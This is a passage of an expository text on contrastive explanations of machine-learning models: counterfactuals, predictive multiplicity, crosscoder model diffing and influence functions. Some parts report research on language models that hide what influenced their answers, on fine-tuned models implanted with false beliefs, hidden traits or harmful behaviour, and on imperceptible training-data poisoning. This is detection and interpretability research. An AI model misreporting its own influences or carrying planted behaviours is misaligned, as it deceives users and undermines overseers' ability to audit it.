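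The usual remedy is to return several alternatives and require them to differ from one another. For this reason, *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) lists diversity among the desirable properties of counterfactuals. Having several alternatives helps the applicant, who knows better than the lender whether she could more easily earn more or repay some debt. But if she is given three options, she may assume there are no others.

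Changing the distance measure can break the tie, but the result then depends on the measure. With ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest approval changes both features by about 1.5, a distance of about 2.1, compared with 3 for changing one feature alone. Another measure adds up the changes again but divides each by how much the feature typically varies, say 20 for income and 5 for debt. Raising her income by 3 then counts as 0.15 and cutting her debt by 3 counts as 0.6, so the nearest approval changes only her income. The lender's rule is the same in all three calculations, but someone who received only one of the answers might conclude that it gives more weight to income than to debt, when it weights them equally.

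No measure is neutral, so a lender should at least disclose which one it uses. Adding up the changes is practical because it tends to alter few features. State and colleagues let users set their own conditions on the answer. Their software can also describe a whole range of inputs, so it doesn't have to choose a nearest one. In their example, a decision tree predicts whether a cup of water is liquid from the room temperature and the number of degrees that a heater adds. If the room is at −10 °C, the water is liquid only when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees.

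These answers are exact for decision trees. For another kind of model, the software needs a tree that imitates it, and the answers are only as accurate as the imitation. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that such simplified models can be accurate near one case and misleading elsewhere, and that users need to know where they become unreliable. This matters particularly for counterfactuals, because they describe cases that differ from the actual one.

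### Inputs that no one could have

A search for the smallest change may end at an input that makes no sense. If an applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 5, and only her debt can vary, it would have to fall below −10 for the decision to change. Limits on each feature prevent this, but they still allow strange combinations of individually possible values, such as a first job and thirty years of experience.

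One remedy is to penalise inputs that look unlike the training data. Dhurandhar and colleagues did this with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct typical inputs and does badly on unusual ones. Artelt and Hammer object that small datasets may not be enough to train an autoencoder. In their survey, Poché and colleagues point out that this method also uses one model to explain another. They favour real examples from the training data, which are plausible by definition.

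For the applicant with an income of 47, the nearest past applicant whom rule A approves has an income of 52. She would learn about a real person who got a loan, but might think she needs 5 more when a little over 3 would be enough. This error can be larger when the data is sparser.

### Changes that a person can make

A plausible alternative may still be useless to the person who asked, because they may not be able to make the change. For example, a young applicant can't become ten years older in a month. Algorithmic recourse, which is advice that someone can follow to reverse an automated decision, must therefore be limited to changes the person can make. A simple way to do this is to mark age as fixed and search over the other features.

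Holding features such as age fixed in the search for a contrasting input is sensible for advice but can make for a worse explanation. If the nearest approved input differs from a refused loan applicant's only in age, then age explains why she was refused rather than approved, and she may want to know that in order to complain. A search that holds age fixed would produce the advice to earn more and hide the role of age. The lender could give her both answers and label them as an explanation and as advice.

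A harder problem arises when changing one feature causes another to change. The applicant with an income of 47 and a debt of 10 would be approved if she earned 51 and her debt stayed the same, because that would leave 41. But to earn 51 she has to take a job further away, and she borrows 2 for a car. Her debt is now 12, which leaves 39, and the lender refuses her again. The counterfactual was correct under the lender's rule, but it did not account for the connection between her income and her debt.

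The proposed fix is to search over actions instead of inputs. The search traces each action's effects on the other features through a structural causal model, like those in Miller's definition, and then checks the decision. If every extra 2 in income brings an extra 1 in debt, she needs a rise of more than 6, not 3. This method needs a correct causal model of people, whereas an ordinary counterfactual needs only the predictor function. A lender that learned its rule from past decisions may know very little about what causes its applicants' debts.

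Even good recourse reverses only the decision, so an applicant could follow the advice, get the loan and then be unable to repay it. In *Counterfactual Training* (2026), Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues therefore want applicants who follow the advice to end up resembling people who repaid their loans.

### The overlap with adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a model give a wrong output. An attacker finds one by searching for a nearby input that receives a different output, and the same kind of search finds counterfactual explanations. Poché and colleagues use the same formula for both, but in their scheme a counterfactual from real data must be a training example, while an adversarial example can be any input.

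Suppose that changing a few pixels turns a classifier's output from "cat" to "dog". The statement "it would have returned 'dog' if these pixels had been slightly different" is true of the predictor function, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the classifier treats as a cat. Penalties for implausible inputs help to filter out such answers. However, Altmeyer and colleagues note that one can find plausible counterfactuals even for a model that is highly vulnerable to implausible ones. For such a model, the filter makes the explanation look better without making the model less fragile.

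One proposal is to change the model itself. During training, the procedure repeatedly searches for counterfactuals of the current model and penalises the model when the finished ones look unlike real examples of the target class. It also takes counterfactuals from partway through the search and trains the model to resist them as adversarial examples. If the developer marks a feature such as age as fixed, the procedure makes the model less sensitive to it.

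In experiments by Altmeyer and colleagues, their training method reduced the implausibility of the counterfactuals by up to 90%. With some features fixed, reaching the desired output took a 19% smaller change on average, and the models became more robust to adversarial attacks. These results are encouraging for developers who can still change their model, but they don't help an applicant whom an existing model has refused, because the retrained model is a different predictor and might have decided her case differently. Altmeyer and colleagues treat each fixed feature separately, which they acknowledge is a simplification, since an older applicant may also have more education.

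### Changing the prompt

A language model's input is text, and the obvious way to change it is to remove part of it. *DeltaTrace* (2026) describes a method that replaces selected tokens in a prompt with a neutral marker and measures how much less likely the model's original response becomes. The method then divides this difference among the replaced tokens so that their contributions, positive or negative, add up to the total. Because it compares two inputs but does not specify an alternative output, it shows which parts of the prompt supported the response but not what the model would have written without them.

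Tan and colleagues combined both kinds of comparison. They identified which words favoured a wrong token over the right one, then masked the highest-ranked words. Masking about two words was enough, on average, to stop the model choosing the wrong token. This is a useful check on the attributions, though a masked prompt may be as unrealistic as an implausible loan applicant.

One can also ask a language model to classify a text and then edit the text so that the model would have classified it differently. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested such edits by giving the edited text back to the model. When asked simply for a counterfactual, the models usually produced one that changed the prediction, but they edited far more of the text than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible edit, they typically changed too little, and the prediction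 stayed the same. The pattern held across several models and datasets.

The large edits are easy to explain, because any competent writer can rewrite a negative film review as a positive one without knowing which words led to the original verdict. A minimal edit requires information about where this particular model's verdict changes, and the models in the study showed little sign of having that information. For the loan applicant, a large edit would be like telling her that she would have been approved with an income of 500.

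An edit can also change a model's prediction without making sense to a human reader. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), which covers ten open-weight models, distinguishes faithfulness from agreement with human judgement. A faithful edit has to change the model's own prediction, while agreement depends on whether the model uses the same evidence as people do. If deleting a full stop reverses the prediction, the edit is faithful, and a reader who finds this surprising has reason to doubt the model rather than the explanation.

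### Reporting what made the difference

Judging a change that someone else has specified should be easier for a model than finding one. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models quiz questions along with an answer suggested by the user, and had each model end its reply by naming any information its answer relied on. They checked this claim by asking the question four more times without the suggestion, since a model's answer can vary between runs. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present and at most once in the four runs without it. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without the suggestion, or did not follow the suggestion in the first place. They left out the cases in between.

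Eleven frontier models did poorly. Nine acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1 to 31% of cases. The other two did so more often, but they also named suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5 mini named the suggestion in 71% of the cases where it had made a difference and in 65% of those where it had not. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%.

Zhou and colleagues score both kinds of error with balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions. A model that guesses, or always gives the same reply, scores 0.50. GPT-5.5 scores (0.55 + 0.77)/2 = 0.66, and none of the eleven models scored higher.

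Training helped much more than instructions. Zhou and colleagues took replies from four smaller open models and corrected only the final statement, so that it named the suggestion if and only if the extra runs had shown it to be influential. They then trained each model on its own corrected replies. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy on user suggestions rose from 0.49 to 0.86. When the untrained model was instead told to name only information that had changed its answer, it scored 0.51. Training the model to admit the influence in its reasoning, which users don't see, gave a score of 0.74 for the reasoning but 0.50 for the final statement.

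The high scores need careful interpretation, because a rule that names the suggestion whenever it matches the answer would score between 0.76 and 0.89 without using any information about the model. The rule does well because models seldom give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. Cases where the answer and suggestion agree are more informative, since the rule does no better than chance on them. In those cases, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.77, up from 0.49, so it had learned to do more than detect agreement, although it was still wrong fairly often.

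The training did not carry over to every kind of information. It also covered retrieved passages, the output of software tools and another AI's answers. The trained model improved on some kinds it had not seen, such as claims of expertise, but hardly improved when the suggested answer was in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. A version trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting the influence of tools, falling from 0.72 to 0.53.

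The tests used short-answer questions and counted a suggestion as non-influential if it only strengthened an answer the model would have given anyway. Within those limits, a model's statement about what changed its answer is a prediction that anyone with access to the model can check. For high-stakes uses, Zhou and colleagues recommend checking it by rerunning the model, leaving out one piece of information at a time, although this takes more computation as the number of pieces grows.

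## Contrasts with other models

Rerunning a model without part of its input shows what its output depends on. The refused applicant could also ask what a different model would have decided. Rule B copies the nearest past decision, so it would have approved her with no change to her income. Her 47 is closer to the 52 of the past applicant who was approved than to the 40 of the one who was refused.

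She might then ask why the lender uses rule A rather than another rule that fits the past cases equally well. She might also ask which difference between the two rules makes them disagree about her. Anyone can answer the second question by reading rules A and B, but for two large neural networks, researchers have to search for the difference inside the models.

### Models that fit equally well

With only one feature, rule B also amounts to a cutoff. It approves incomes above 46, halfway between 40 and 52, whereas rule A approves incomes above 50. Every whole-number cutoff from 40 to 51 fits all six past cases. Seven of these twelve cutoffs approve an income of 47 and five refuse it, and the past decisions alone give the lender no reason to prefer one over another.

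Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. The usual definition is:

R(ε) = all models f in the class 𝓕 with err(f) ≤ err(f₀) + ε

𝓕 is the kind of model under consideration, here all cutoffs. f₀ is a reference model, usually the most accurate one. The error err is the share of cases a model gets wrong, and ε is a small margin. If models in the set give the same person different predictions, the problem shows predictive multiplicity.

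Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two ways to measure it. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one other model in the set. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced the reference model with one other model from the set.

Suppose the lender tolerates one error in six. Cutoffs from 30 to 59 now qualify. A cutoff of 35 would approve the past applicant with 40, and a cutoff of 55 would refuse the one with 52. Two of the six outcomes depend on the choice of cutoff, so the ambiguity is 33%. But no single qualifying cutoff changes both outcomes, so the discrepancy is 17%.

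Accuracy limits the discrepancy. When there are only two possible outputs, two models can disagree about a case only if one of them gets it wrong, so their disagreements can't outnumber their combined errors. This gives the bound that Marx and colleagues prove:

discrepancy ≤ 2 × err(f₀) + ε

Rule A makes no errors on the six cases, so its bound is 1/6, which equals the discrepancy in the example. For less accurate models, the bound allows much more disagreement. Marx and colleagues construct 100 cases with two yes-or-no features, 25 for each combination, in which the right answer is "yes" if exactly one feature is present. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cutoff, can get at most three of the four combinations right. Four such classifiers reach this limit, each wrong about a different combination. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, and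 the prediction for each of the 100 cases depends on which classifier is used.

The choice of data also affects which disagreements are found. Marx and colleagues count them in the training data, where rules A and B agree about everyone. Their measures would miss the applicant with 47 because she was not among the six training applicants. *Data as a Lever* (2025) defines the set of models by their loss on the training data but counts conflicts in separate test data, while *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses test data to decide which models belong in the set. Ambiguity and discrepancy both describe a whole group, so neither is enough for someone who wants to know about her own case.

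Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, therefore suggest a conflict ratio for each person, which is the share of models in the set that give the less common prediction. It ranges from 0, when all models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. With the twelve cutoffs that make no errors, the applicant's conflict ratio is 5/12, or 0.42, close to an even split. An applicant with an income of 20 has a ratio of 0.

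### How often good models disagree

Marx and colleagues applied their measures to eight American datasets about people who were rearrested or failed to appear in court. They considered all linear classifiers whose error rate was within one percentage point of the best classifier's. Depending on the dataset, between 4% and 53% of people would receive a different prediction from at least one of these classifiers than from the best one. In data on COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, the ambiguity was 44% and the discrepancy 17%. The best classifier for that data was wrong about a third of the time, so the bound allowed a discrepancy of up to 66%.

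The most accurate classifier predicted that one person in the COMPAS data would be rearrested. Another classifier had the same error rates to within a tenth of a percentage point and agreed with the first about almost everyone else, but predicted that this person would not be rearrested. In the dataset on violent crime, 73% of African Americans could receive conflicting predictions, compared with 37% of white people.

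These figures come from an exact search, which is possible for linear classifiers but not for most other models. When Marx and colleagues instead trained 1,100 classifiers with a standard method and varied its settings, they found an ambiguity of only 10% in the COMPAS data, so a quick search can miss most of the ambiguity. Frohnapfel and colleagues had more success by varying the training data as well as the settings. With 500 decision trees, they found an ambiguity of 48% on a version of the COMPAS data, compared with 52% for the complete set of more than two million trees. Even so, a conflict ratio of 0 from such a search may only mean that the models were too similar.

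They recommend that people review cases with a high conflict ratio instead of relying on the software. They also argue that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons, and that conflict ratios are one way to do so. This is their interpretation of the law, and the technical standards meant to specify how to measure performance were unfinished when they wrote.

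More recent evidence suggests that disagreement need not be so common. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They trained new models on releases between 2010 and 2018 and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random from a pool of 78 gave the same person the same prediction 91% of the time. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people, and most of the others were close to the threshold between the two possible predictions.

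The two figures are consistent because a case counts as contested if even one model disagrees with the rest. The disagreements make up 9% of all comparisons but fall entirely within the 30% of people whose cases are contested, so two random models disagree on those cases about 30% of the time. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements helped limit disagreement. They admitted only models that had similar error rates across demographic groups and that never lowered a person's risk score because of an unfavourable feature. But 78 models are a small sample of those that would qualify, and adding more can raise the share of contested cases but not lower it.

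Their remedy is to give each person the lowest risk score that any model in the pool assigns. A person then benefits from a more favourable model without having to find it and appeal. Compared with their ordinary scoring models, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly classed as reoffenders from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how one weighs the two errors, which the number of competing models doesn't determine.

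Many systems produce a risk estimate or a rank instead of a yes or no. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the two measures to such cases by counting people whose estimate changes by at least a chosen amount. But a change in score doesn't necessarily change the decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a selective American university in which two similarly accurate models scored 19,545 applications. The models were trained on slightly different historical data and placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

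When officers saw the more favourable score, the applicant's chance of admission did not meaningfully increase on average, even if the models disagreed substantially. So even if another model would have ranked a rejected student higher, this would usually not explain her rejection. The officers treated the score as one piece of information among many, and the university never used it as a cutoff. If a lender's software makes the decision by itself, the choice of model could explain a rejection.

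### Black boxes and readable models

Among models that fit equally well, some may be much easier to understand than others. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that this should decide which model to use. As Räz reports her argument, methods that explain a black box replace it with an approximation, so their explanations are bound to be false in places. A short list of rules needs no approximation, because people can read the model itself. If the list predicts about as well as the black box, there is no reason to accept the black box and its inaccurate explanations.

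Räz worries, however, that a readable model may lose some accuracy. He regards this as a different way of getting the facts wrong, because a less accurate model captures less of what it is supposed to predict. We may learn little about who will repay a loan from an explanation of a poor model, even if the explanation is entirely true of that model.

Accurate and readable models can be expected to exist often, because if very many models fit the data about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple. Marx and colleagues note that Semenova and Rudin have used the size of the Rashomon set to work out when simple models perform well. For tabular data, where each column has a plain meaning such as age or income, Räz accepts results from 2021 in which readable and opaque models performed similarly.

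The Catalan data supports this. An auditor had recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Singh and Castillo compared CatBoost with a scoring system that gives each feature a whole-number weight, adds up the points and applies a cutoff. They measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. CatBoost scored 78.1% on the training data against 75.8% for the scoring system, but only 70.7% against 70.0% on the test data. The scoring system wrongly flagged fewer people but missed more reoffenders.

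This result comes from one task, and CatBoost might have done better without the restriction on unfavourable features that it shared with the scoring systems. Readable models can also be inaccurate. RisCanvi already uses logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, and it reached only 55.3% on the same test, though it was trained on far less data.

Where a readable model performs as well as a black box, a lender can't defend the black box by saying it predicts better. But even if the lender switched to a readable model, the choice of which one would still matter to applicants. All 78 models in the Catalan pool are readable scoring systems, and they still disagree about almost a third of the people. Someone refused under one of them could read exactly why, and could also point to another that would have approved her.

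The case for readable models is much weaker for images and text. Räz notes that deep neural networks may be the better choice there. Nobody can read a language model with billions of parameters the way they would read a list of rules, so researchers who want to know why two such models behave differently need another method.

### Finding what differs inside two models

*Model diffing* compares the internal activity of two models to find what one has and the other lacks. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare it to how programmers review a new version of software by reading the changes instead of the entire program. Model diffing is useful because it may reveal differences that nobody expected, while ordinary tests can find only behaviour that someone thought to test for.

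When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers suspect that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, and that a model packs in more concepts than it has numbers to represent them separately. A single number therefore rarely has a clear meaning. A crosscoder is a small network that translates the activations of both models into one long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. With x_A and x_B for the activations of models A and B, it computes:

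u = ½(E_A x_A + E_B x_B)

z = u with its largest entries kept and all others set to 0

x̂_A = D_A z and x̂_B = D_B z

The encoders E_A and E_B turn each model's activations into scores for the features. The crosscoder averages the two sets of scores and keeps only the highest. The decoders D_A and D_B then approximately reconstruct each model's activations from the remaining scores. Training adjusts all four matrices to make the reconstructions as accurate as possible.

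Both models share the features in z, but each has its own decoder. For each feature, a decoder contains a vector that specifies what the feature adds to that model's activations. If the vector is long for model A and almost zero for model B, the feature helps to reconstruct A but not B. The relative decoder norm expresses this as a share:

R_A = length in A / (length in A + length in B)

A value near 1 suggests that the feature belongs to A, a value near 0 that it belongs to B, and a value near 0.5 that the models share it. Researchers then look at the texts that activate the feature most strongly. They also steer the model by adding the feature's vector to its activations, or subtracting it from them, while the model generates text. If the behaviour changes as expected, the feature has at least some influence on it.

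### Features that only seem to belong to one model

A feature can look exclusive to one model because of how the crosscoder was trained. One way to keep few features active is to add a penalty that grows with a feature's activation and the length of its decoder vectors. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this penalty because earlier work by Minder and colleagues linked it to shrinkage and latent decoupling.

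A small calculation shows how shrinkage arises. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1, and the most accurate decoder vectors would have a length of 1 in model A and 0.2 in model B. The reconstruction error is the square of any shortfall in length, and the penalty is half the length. Keeping the full vector in B would add a penalty of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, while dropping it adds an error of only 0.2² = 0.04, so training shrinks it to zero. The vector in A shrinks too, but only to 0.75. R_A is then exactly 1 instead of the correct 0.83, even though model B also uses the feature.

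Another fault, latent decoupling, occurs when both models have a concept but the crosscoder represents it with one feature for model A and another feature, or several, for model B. Each feature then looks exclusive to one model, even though both models have the concept.

The equations above include one correction. The crosscoder keeps a fixed number of the highest scores, on average, and sets the rest to zero, so shortening a decoder vector does not lower the training loss. But this version tends to make the opposite mistake. A shared feature improves two reconstructions and an exclusive one improves only one, so the crosscoder usually keeps shared features over exclusive ones, and real differences may never appear in the list.

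Jiralerspong and Bricken deal with this by dividing the features into a set for model A, a set for model B and a shared set. They fix the decoder vectors of A's features at zero in model B, and vice versa. They first tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. Their crosscoder found more of these 102 than the standard one did, especially when it had fewer features than there were concepts. However, it usually also produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts represented by features reserved for one model.

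The design risks false alarms because a feature in a reserved place has a decoder norm of exactly 1 or 0 whatever it represents. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra errors because they consider false alarms better than missed differences in a safety audit. That seems reasonable if someone checks every alarm, but a feature's place in the list is therefore not evidence that the other model lacks it.

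They therefore built a separate test for real models. Without using the crosscoder, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They then steered the first model with a feature and the second with its translation, and a language model rated how similar the resulting texts were. If the behaviour did not carry over, the feature scored high for exclusivity. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, far more of the reserved features reached the top score than of the most one-sided features in a standard crosscoder. This is useful evidence, though a feature can also fail to carry over because the linear map translates it badly.

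Qwen's reserved set included a feature for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening or weakening it changed how much the model censored itself on topics sensitive in China. The standard crosscoder yielded only one broad version of this feature in the comparison of Llama and Qwen. Llama's set included a feature for which strengthening led the model to assert American superiority, though weakening had no clear effect. In a second comparison, of GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, a feature in GPT-OSS controlled whether the model refused to reproduce copyrighted text.

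### What a narrow training step changed

Developers often compare a model with a version of itself after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. If the examples are all about one topic, the change may affect few texts and still have serious effects on behaviour. Kassem and colleagues designed their Delta-Crosscoder for this situation. It reserves 80% of its features for differences, and adds a term to the training objective:

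‖(x_ft − x_base) − (D_ft − D_base)z_Δ‖²

Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model, "base" for the original, and z_Δ for the features outside the shared set. The term is small only if these features predict how the two models' activations differ. Shared features can't reduce the term, so the crosscoder has to use the unshared ones to account for the change. To make the change easier to find, Kassem and colleagues had the original model answer 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model another 100,000. Both models then processed both sets of answers.

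They tried this on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned for testing. Two had learned false information, for example that professional bakers recommend baking cakes at 450 °F. One had learned to hint at the word "gold" without saying it, and another had acquired a preference for cats from training on seemingly meaningless numbers. The other six had become broadly harmful after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports.

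In all ten models, Delta-Crosscoder found at least one feature that Kassem and colleagues judged responsible for the new behaviour. An earlier design with designated shared features succeeded on six, and standard crosscoders on four or five, depending on whether one counts the successes the paper lists or uses its total. Some of the ten successes are weaker than others. For the model with a preference for cats, steering had little consistent effect on general prompts, though subtracting the feature stopped the model from naming cats when asked for its favourite animal.

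Kassem and colleagues say that their method has no false positives at the level of whole models, but there they count the times it failed to find anything. To test for actual false positives, they ran it on two identical copies of Llama. The shares all lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so no feature appeared to belong to one copy. The result is reassuring, but the test was rather easy, since identical copies have identical activations for the same text. A harder test would compare models with many irrelevant differences. They also examined the three most one-sided features in each fine-tuned model, and in most cases only the first had an effect, so researchers still have to test whether a one-sided feature matters.

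A crosscoder may not be necessary. Kassem and colleagues compared their results with those of the Activation Difference Lens, a method in which an AI agent studies the activation differences directly and questions the model. A language model graded how well each method's results revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning. The methods did about equally well on most tasks, but the agent did better at identifying the liking for cats.

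### Whether another model can explain this one's output

One might object that none of these comparisons explains why the applicant was refused. Rule A compared 47 with 50 and would have refused her even if nobody had thought of rule B, so it is unclear how rule B's verdict could help explain how rule A reached its own.

This is correct as a point about computation. The Catalan models, for example, mostly agree in their predictions but give the same features considerably different weights. If a second model makes the same prediction as the first, we still don't know whether it used the same information, and we know even less if its prediction differs.

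A defender of model contrasts can reply that they are meant to explain the choice of model or the effect of a training step, not the computation. However, rule B doesn't explain why the lender chose rule A. It shows only that a better fit to the past cases was not a good reason to choose it. Still, whatever the lender's reasons, the choice made a difference to the applicant's outcome, even though it was not a step in rule A's calculation.

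The choice of model does not affect every applicant. The applicant with an income of 20 is refused under all twelve cutoffs, and also under the less accurate ones from 30 to 59, so it would be misleading to tell him that he was refused because the lender used rule A rather than rule B. A conflict ratio above 0 helps identify the people for whom the choice of model belongs in the explanation.

This works only if some standard limits the alternatives. The lender could also have approved everyone, and compared with that rule, every refusal depends on the choice of model. The Rashomon set excludes that rule because it gets half of the six past cases wrong. But accuracy may be the wrong standard if the past decisions were unfair. A rule that departs from them might then be the one the applicant should be able to cite. Räz worries that an explanation that holds a model fixed can keep it from being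 questioned, and the same worry applies here to the data.

The concession in the reply is too large in the case of fine-tuning. The original and fine-tuned models have the same history up to the last training step, so researchers can attribute the differences between them to that step. They can then test the features they find by intervening on one model at a time. Kassem and colleagues used the comparison with the original model only to find a feature. When they subtracted it from the harmful models, those models gave fewer harmful answers, which is evidence about how they produce their answers. The effect was incomplete, though, so the feature is probably only part of the explanation.

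Adding the same feature to the original models made them harmful too. Kassem and colleagues take this to mean that the original models already had a capacity for such behaviour but did not normally use it. If so, the fine-tuning activated an existing capacity rather than creating a new one. Neither a one-sided decoder norm nor a list of features that supposedly belong to one model can distinguish between these possibilities.

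Comparing Llama and Qwen explains less about training, because different companies built them with different data and designs. The comparison suggests that a feature affects Qwen's answers about China, but it does not show whether the feature came from the original training texts or from later fine-tuning. To find out, researchers would have to compare versions of Qwen from different stages of its training.

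Every comparison of this kind also leaves out whatever the two models share. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users and translated it into Qwen's activations through the shared features. Qwen then began to flatter users in much the same way. They did this to check that the crosscoder had matched the models correctly, but the result also means that someone who reads only the features exclusive to each model could miss a tendency to flatter that both have.

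## Contrasts with other training data

Comparing two finished models may show how they differ inside, but it seldom shows which training examples made them differ. One can test this by changing the examples, retraining with the same setup, and seeing what the new model does. Methods that measure or estimate such effects are called training data attribution. The most direct method, leave-one-out retraining, deletes a single example and trains again.

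The loan case is small enough to do this by hand. A deletion can move rule A's threshold only by changing the mean income of the refused or the approved group:

| Deleted past applicant | Mean of refused | Mean of approved | Threshold | Decision on an income of 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 50 | Refused |
| 20 | 35 | 70 | 52.5 | Refused |
| 30 | 30 | 70 | 50 | Refused |
| 40 | 25 | 70 | 47.5 | Refused |
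| 52 | 30 | 79 | 54.5 | Refused |
| 60 | 30 | 75 | 52.5 | Refused |
| 98 | 30 | 56 | 43 | Approved |

So rule A refused the applicant rather than approving her because the past cases included someone with an income of 98. That person got a loan, so the 98 raised the mean of the approved group, and the threshold rose with it. This may surprise the applicant, who might expect past approvals to help her. If the recipe had used medians instead of means, the threshold would have been 45 and she would have got the loan with the 98 still in the data. A data contrast holds the recipe fixed, much as an input contrast holds the model fixed, and here she could reasonably object to either the recipe or the data.

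An example can be altered instead of deleted. She would also have got the loan if the 98 had been any income below 80. Deleting the record of the applicant with 40 leaves her refused, but if the lender had approved that applicant, the threshold would have been 43.75 and rule A would have approved her too. Whether the 40 explains her refusal therefore depends on whether we compare the actual record with no record or with the same record and the opposite decision.

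### Estimating the effect of a deletion

Six past cases take six retrainings, but a million examples would take a million. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoid this with a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s. They work out how the trained parameters would shift if one example counted very slightly less, and extrapolate to removing it altogether. The resulting estimate is:

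change in L(z_test) ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the deleted example, z_test is the case to be explained, and n is the number of training examples. L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on one example. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇L(z), the gradient, gives the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the loss on z rise fastest. Training on z held that loss down, so without z the parameters drift that way. An example with a high loss tends to have a large gradient, which is why outliers can have so much influence.
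- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over the training data curves in each direction, and so how strongly the other examples resist the drift. Multiplying by its inverse makes the shift large where they resist little.
- ∇L(z_test) converts the shift in the parameters into a change in the loss on the case to be explained.

We can try the first two of these on rule A, because the mean of a group is the number m that minimises the average of ½(x − m)² over the group. For the approved applicants, m is 70. The gradient for the applicant with 98 is 70 − 98 = −28, the curvature is 1, and the group has three members. The formula predicts that deleting the 98 lowers the mean by 28/3, to about 60.7, which puts the threshold at 45.3. The true mean is 56 and the true threshold is 43. The estimated shift is a third too small because removing one applicant in three is a large change.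 In a group of 3,000, it would be too small by one part in 3,000. Even with three members, the estimates give the right decision for all six deletions.

The loss in the formula compares "refused" with all the other outputs at once, as an attribution of a probability does, rather than with a single foil. But the same calculation works for any smooth function of the parameters, so replacing the loss with the foil's score minus the fact's score gives an estimate for a specific foil.

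For a network with a million parameters, H would have a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang never compute it in full. They approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the gradient for the test case once and reuse it for every training example.

Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would soon return to hospital. The data included 24 young children, of whom three had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned. A model trained on the reduced data misjudged many children in the test data. The reason was not obvious from its weights, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the feature marking a patient as a child. But in the influence scores for one misjudged child, the four remaining children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patients.

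They also used the scores to choose training images to tamper with. Their classifier distinguished dogs from fish, and they trained only its last layer, on 1,800 photographs. Imperceptibly altering one training photograph per test image reversed 335 of 591 correct test predictions, and altering ten reversed all but one. They retrained the classifier after each alteration, so they measured these effects directly. For those 335 predictions, the classifier would have given another answer if one training photograph had been invisibly different. Like an adversarial example, this shows that the prediction is fragile but reveals little about how the classifier tells a dog from a fish.

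### Checking the estimates against retraining

The estimates are good for simple models. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, picked a digit it got wrong, and retrained the model without each of the 500 most influential training images, one at a time. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. For a small neural network and its 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

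This last figure looks better than it is, because after each deletion Koh and Liang continued training the network from its trained parameters instead of retraining it from scratch. The starting point makes no difference in logistic regression, which has only one best solution. But a neural network has many good solutions, and training that starts at the old one tends to stay near it.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, tested both ways of retraining. They deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and correlated the estimated changes in test loss with the actual ones. These are the results for five networks that classify handwritten digits:

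| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained parameters | Adjusted as described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

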